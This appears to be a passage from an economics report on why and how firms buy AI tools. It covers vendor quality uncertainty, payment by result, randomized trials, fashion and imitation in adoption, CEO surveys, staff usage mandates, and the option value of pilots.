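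Investors can sue a company when its AI claims disappoint. Shareholders sued Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, over its AI claims, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that shareholders also sued Microsoft in August 2026, alleging that its leaders had promoted the success of its AI products while the company fell behind other developers. The allegations in both suits are unproven. Such suits typically follow a fall in the share price, long after the company has benefited from the claim.

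A start-up may benefit from calling its product AI even if the label puts off some customers, because the next funding round can be worth more than those customers' purchases. Buyers therefore can't assume the label is there for their benefit.

### Why buyers can't easily tell

Demonstrations don't help buyers much, because the seller picks the examples. Suppose a tool fails on 70 percent of tasks. If the seller tries 20 tasks in private, there is a 76 percent chance that at least five succeed, and the seller can then show only those. If the buyer picks five typical tasks instead, the chance that the tool gets all of them right is about 0.2 percent.

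The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI tools. Suppose a firm has 100,000 tasks a year and values each acceptable result at $1. Half of the vendors have a good tool, half have a poor one, and the firm can't tell which is which.

| | Good tool | Poor tool |
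|---|---|---|
| Acceptable results a year | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Value to the firm | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor's cost | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Vendor's profit at a flat $55,000 | −$5,000 | $25,000 |
| Vendor's profit at 80 cents per acceptable result | $12,000 | −$14,000 |

The average tool is worth $55,000, so the firm won't pay a flat fee above that. At this price the good vendor loses money and leaves, while the poor one profits. The firm then pays $55,000 for a tool worth $20,000, or realizes this and buys nothing, although the good tool would have been worth buying.

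Payment by result reverses this. At 80 cents per acceptable result, the good vendor makes a profit, the firm gains $18,000, and the poor vendor can't afford to make the offer. Real markets work better than the flat-fee row because vendors have reputations and customers talk to each other. But most vendors charge per user or by tokens, so a buyer pays as much for a useless answer as for a good one. The main exception is per-resolution pricing in customer service.

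### Terms that reduce the problem

Payment by result works only if the contract defines an acceptable result and the buyer can check the count. The buyer still bears some costs, because it has to find the failures. The vendor will want a higher price for taking the risk, especially if success depends on the buyer's messy records. At 95 cents per result, the firm in the example would gain only $4,500 a year.

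A trial on the buyer's own work is easier to arrange. The buyer should draw the tasks at random from recent work, keep them from the vendor until the test, and decide beforehand what counts as acceptable. If 80 of 100 results pass, the true rate is probably between about 72 and 88 percent. A trial of that size would easily distinguish the two tools in the table, but not two good ones. The trial should use the version the firm would buy, without the vendor's engineers correcting the output.

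A firm can also negotiate a separate price for AI features and the right to drop them while keeping the rest of the software, so that it doesn't keep paying for features few employees use. Requiring the seller to disclose when people do the work instead of AI would expose an arrangement like the one alleged at Nate. A short first contract limits the loss if the product disappoints, as long as the firm can take its data with it.

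A vendor that refuses these terms may still have a good product, because a company as large as Microsoft has no need to rewrite its contract for a customer with 40 employees. But a small firm can often pay by the month at first, even at a higher rate, and check a hundred results before it commits to a year.

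## Why firms buy AI when something simpler would do

A firm may buy AI even when its managers know that a form or a script would do the job, because the person who decides can gain from the purchase while the firm loses. But buying AI before it pays for itself can also be sensible if the firm learns from it or prepares for better models. The table lists six ways a firm can end up with AI it doesn't need.

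| Explanation | Who decides | What that person gains | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | An executive who can't tell whether AI will pay | Safety from blame, because rivals did the same | Firms buy after rivals buy, whether or not the rivals profit |
| Fashion | A chief executive | A reputation for being modern | Reputation and pay rise with spending even when profit doesn't |
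| Pressure from above | A chief executive who answers to a board and investors | Job security or a higher share price | Spending follows the board's mood, not results |
| Rewards for launching | The manager of an AI project | A promotion before the results come in | Projects fade once their managers move on |
| Staff mandates | An executive who sets a usage target | Adoption figures to show | Use clusters at the target and drops when the target does |
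| Technology before problem | Whoever holds the AI budget | Credit for spending it | Nobody priced an alternative |

### Copying other firms

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that organisations in the same field grow more alike. Funders and regulators press them to conform, their professional staff share the same training, and managers who are unsure what works copy other organisations. Harrison (2024) recounts one of their cases in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, a New York public television station facing deep budget cuts. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure, partly to "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern". Consultants advise many clients, so the same few ideas spread widely.

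Copying can be reasonable when a small firm can't afford to test a product, because a careful rival's purchase is some evidence that the product is worth buying. But if ten rivals all copied the same company, their ten purchases are little better evidence than one.

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) distinguishes firms that copy what is common from firms that copy what visibly succeeds. This suggests testing whether firms learn from each other by checking whether they buy AI after their rivals profit from it or merely after their rivals buy it. The paper's results come from a computer simulation, so they can't show which kind of copying is more common among real firms.

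Firms can also be misled by copying successful companies. Yu and colleagues found that large American technology companies with more advanced AI adoption tended to have more employees and a higher market value relative to their assets. A smaller firm might conclude that AI made these companies valuable, but they may have been valuable before they adopted it.

Surveys of chief executives show a fear of falling behind, but how widespread it appears depends on the question asked. IBM (2025) reported that 64 percent of those it surveyed said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. A chief executive could agree with that statement after a single hasty purchase, even if it had nothing to do with AI. In the same survey, 65 percent said their organisation was choosing AI uses based on their return.

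For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the consultancy BCG asked chief executives to choose the one statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. In Britain, 26 percent chose pressure to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23 percent in the United States and only 3 percent in India. In every region, more chose confidence that AI would pay off. Executives who felt both could choose only one, so the share who feel pressure is probably higher than these figures.

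Two other surveys seem to contradict each other. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65 percent of chief executives feared missing opportunities because they had invested too little. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 65 percent worried more about investing too much than too little. Dataiku mentioned intense competition among vendors and the lack of a clear market leader in its question, which encourages cautious answers. Each result also suits the company that published it, since Cisco sells the networks that AI runs on and Dataiku sells software for keeping AI under control.

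### What fashion does for reputation and pay

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) describes management fashions as temporary, widely shared beliefs spread by "fashion setters" such as business schools. These setters compete with one another, and a school that is late to a new idea looks out of date, so it has reason to promote the idea before anyone knows whether it works.

The best evidence that people benefit from following fashions in technology comes from older technologies. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) studied 109 large American companies between 1994 and 2003, and eight technologies that were fashionable for a time, including e-commerce and customer databases. When the press mentioned a company more often alongside a rising technology, the company's reputation improved the next year, even if it had not invested in the technology.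 For every $1 million a company invested, its chief executive typically earned about $45,000 more the following year, regardless of how the company performed.

Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the next year but better by the third year. A chief executive could therefore receive the raise while the purchase was still hurting the company's performance, and retire before anyone knew whether it had paid off.

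These results are correlations, and one of them can't hold for large sums. Wang reports that $1 million of investment was associated with a gain of 0.66 points in reputation on a scale of 1 to 10. At that rate, $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. But the direction of the results is plausible, as is the finding that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked.

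Most of the eight technologies became a normal part of business. A firm can buy something useful for a bad reason, so evidence that AI is fashionable doesn't show that it is a bad investment.

### Boards, investors and the 94 percent

BCG's best-known finding is that 94 percent of organisations would keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off in 2026, but this doesn't prove that firms don't care about returns. BCG asked organisations what they planned to do if their AI investments did not produce "the desired financial impact" within 12 months. Six percent would pull back, 24 percent would add resources or bring in outside experts, and 70 percent chose "stay the course/make strategic changes".

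A firm could have chosen that last answer if it planned to cancel its three worst projects and put the money into a better one, or if it hoped to gain $1 million and would carry on after gaining $500,000. BCG's press release describes the 94 percent as chief executives who would keep investing "at current or higher levels", but the most popular answer mentioned no level, and only 640 of the 2,360 respondents were chief executives.

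In the same survey, about 70 percent of chief executives fell into a group that invests only where it sees evident value and low risk, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness to pay for AI regardless of its value. In July, nearly nine in ten chief executives told BCG that they saw some cost or revenue benefit in targeted areas, according to *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution* (Seppä, Berthion and colleagues, 2026). A chief executive could give that answer after one successful project, but it suggests that many of those who kept investing had some reason to.

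In Dataiku's February and March 2026 survey of 900 chief executives of large companies, 72 percent of the American respondents said their board was pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Insisting on measurable results might prevent bad purchases, so this isn't evidence that boards want AI regardless of cost.

The threat to chief executives' jobs is more worrying because it gives them good reason to keep funding a failed project instead of admitting the failure. Eighty percent of those surveyed by Dataiku said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed, and half of those surveyed by BCG said their job stability depended on getting AI right. Investors can add to the temptation by rewarding an AI announcement before there are any results, as they did with Allbirds.

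### Budgets, launches and mandates

Managers further down can have similar incentives. In the expense-claims example, suppose head office pays for AI from a central fund, but departments pay for ordinary software themselves. The AI product saves the department $70,000 a year in clerical costs and costs it nothing. The form saves $60,000 and costs the department $10,000. A manager who looks only at the department's budget will choose the AI, which leaves the department $20,000 better off than the form would, while the firm as a whole loses $20,000.

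A central AI fund also encourages people to choose the technology before the problem. Chief executives told BCG that they had committed more than 30 percent of their 2026 AI investment to agents. The projects this money funds may be worthwhile, but a department that applies for it has to propose an agent. If the manager is promoted when the agent launches, someone else will have to answer for the results two years later. There is less good evidence on how firms reward project managers than on how they pay chief executives.

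The evidence on staff mandates is much better. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees tried the assistant for the first time, which was presumably the aim. But query counts bunched at 200, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

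The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Queries fell by 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop, and useful queries hardly changed.

Sales staff also sold 7 percent more. Time saved probably can't explain the whole increase, because 60 queries at two minutes each come to only two hours a month, or little more than 1 percent of working time. Other parts of the new incentives may have helped. Even so, the study shows that a firm with a usage target can badly overestimate how much its employees want the tool.

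The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that some employers were changing their incentives as costs became a problem. Amazon closed its token leaderboard and then revised its guideline for software engineers, but said that AI metrics still count, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Other employers still require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

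### Good reasons to buy before AI pays

People get better at using AI with practice, as developers seem to have done at the software company that set out to double its pull requests. If that company had waited for a better model, it would probably have missed some of the gain.

A firm can also prepare for future models by keeping tidy records and a set of 200 real tasks with agreed answers, which will still be useful when the current model is obsolete. Running all 200 tasks on a new model would cost about $1,400, based on the $7.09 per coding task that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. The firm would also need time to check the results. Elaborate workarounds for one model's weaknesses, by contrast, may be worthless within months.

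AI may help a firm keep its staff, and a firm that bans it may struggle to hire people like the developers who refused to join METR's second trial. If replacing an employee costs $50,000, a $30-a-month licence pays for itself when it lowers their yearly chance of leaving by 0.72 percentage points. Retention can't justify the $10,200 a month that Ramp's heaviest spenders pay per employee, because a year of that costs more than twice as much as replacing the person.

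Buying AI to match rivals makes sense when they can use it to charge less or deliver sooner. The web-design agency in the earlier example had to buy the tool to keep any profit. A rival's announcement that it is "AI-first" doesn't create the same need. A firm can tell which situation it is in by asking the customers it lost why they left.

### A pilot that usually fails

Uncertainty can itself be a reason to buy a small amount of AI. A pilot gives a firm an option, meaning the right to go further without any obligation to do so. Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a use worth $1 million, after all the costs of putting it into practice. With $p$ for the chance of success, $B$ for the value of the use and $K$ for the cost of the pilot, the expected net value is

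$$V = pB - K = 0.2 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \$100{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

The firm is right to run such pilots even though four in five fail. On these numbers, the 25 percent success rate for pilots in Project NANDA's small sample would be a good result.

But the answer depends on guesses about the chance of success and the value of the use, and an enthusiastic manager can easily inflate both. The gain disappears if the chance of success is 10 percent, or if the use is worth $500,000. It also disappears if a simpler tool could do much of the job. If ordinary software would deliver $600,000 of the $1 million without a pilot, AI adds only $400,000, and the pilot has an expected loss of $20,000.

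The firm also has to be able to stop if the pilot fails. Suppose a company-wide rollout costs $800,000 and brings in $1.8 million if it works, which gives the net $1 million above. A firm that signs the company-wide contract without a pilot spends the $800,000 whether or not the rollout works. Its expected result is 0.2 × $1.8 million − $800,000, a loss of $440,000. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from being able to stop before the rollout.

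A firm can lose this advantage by running pilots badly. The expected gain falls to zero if managers let each failed pilot continue until it has cost another $125,000, or if they declare about one in six failed pilots a success and the firm then spends $800,000 on a use that doesn't work. A manager whose promotion depends on a launch should therefore not decide whether the pilot succeeded. The firm also needs a written stopping rule before the pilot starts, such as "stop after three months unless 80 of 100 randomly chosen results are acceptable".

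### When waiting is worth more

A firm still has to decide when to start a project that has a positive expected value. Suppose that in a year, better models will raise the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent and will handle everything that today's models can. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Plan | Expected value today |
|---|---|
| Sign the company-wide contract now | −$440,000 |
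| Pilot now and stop if it fails | $100,000 |
| Pilot now and try again in a year if it fails | $118,000 |
| Wait a year, then pilot | $182,000 |

If a pilot fails now, trying again next year adds little. The second pilot has only a 12.5 percent chance of success, because today's models would also have succeeded in most of the cases where next year's would. Waiting is therefore the best plan here, although piloting now is profitable.

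Two things could reverse this. What employees learn from an early pilot could be worth more than the $64,000 difference between the last two plans. The firm should also start now if waiting a year would reduce the value of the use from $1 million to less than $700,000, perhaps because a rival would win the customers first.

Falling prices are a stronger argument against long contracts than against pilots, since much of a pilot's cost is people's time. Suppose a firm commits to paying $500,000 a year for three years, and the market price of the same usage falls by 20 percent a year. Paying the market price each year would have cost $1.22 million instead of $1.5 million. The firm could reasonably accept a long contract if the vendor agreed to pass on price cuts, or if prices seemed likely to rise.

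### Firms that pass over AI that would pay

A firm that turns down a good pilot loses money too, but the loss never appears in its accounts. Colleagues may blame a manager for a failed pilot but not for turning one down. Gong and colleagues note that employees may also be reluctant to use AI because they prefer their routines, resent the time it takes to learn a new tool, or fear that showing what AI can do will put their jobs at risk.

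Firms may also not know where to use AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested this with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All received access to leading models, usage credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

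The start-ups that saw the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI than those that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 percent less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change. Because the examples were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the start-ups that did not see them were missing profitable uses.

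The revenue figure is less informative about a typical firm, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups and the programme lasted only ten weeks. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers, and at that size a few sales can double the total. An established company also has old systems and fixed jobs to work around. The trial also didn't test simpler tools. One start-up rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and collections around AI, and ordinary software might have handled part of that.

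Fifty-one percent of chief executives told Dataiku that they had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Some of these delays were probably mistakes, but others may have kept firms from building something they would have had to scrap.

### Telling fashion from foresight

Nobody yet knows what share of AI spending comes from fashion. Adoption figures don't record why a firm bought AI, and executives who bought it because a rival did will usually give a better-sounding reason in a survey.

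Failed projects are also weak evidence that a firm is chasing fashion. If each of a firm's pilots has an independent 20 percent chance of success, five pilots will all fail 33 percent of the time. For a firm that chases fashion and has a 5 percent chance with each pilot, the figure is 77 percent. Five straight failures are only about 2.4 times as likely at the second firm. Across thousands of firms, researchers could tell the two success rates apart, but they would also need to know what each success was worth, because a 5 percent chance of gaining $10 million easily justifies a $100,000 pilot.

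Early losses followed by later gains don't establish why a firm bought a technology either. Wang found that pattern for technologies that companies had bought partly for show, but a far-sighted firm would expect it too.

A better way to tell whether firms are following fashion or learning from experience is to look at how much they commit before they have evidence, and whether they stop when the evidence is bad. The usage targets and token leaderboards of early 2026 look like fashion, because they rewarded AI use regardless of what it produced. Firms then capped their spending, which looks more like learning. AI spending reached a new peak in October, which could mean that firms had found more good uses for AI or that they were still following each other.

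Contract renewals after press coverage of AI peaks could eventually provide a better test of why firms buy it. If Wang's results carry over to AI, firms will stop gaining reputation from it at that point. Those that bought it mainly for show would then have little reason to renew, so those that keep paying are probably getting something else from it.
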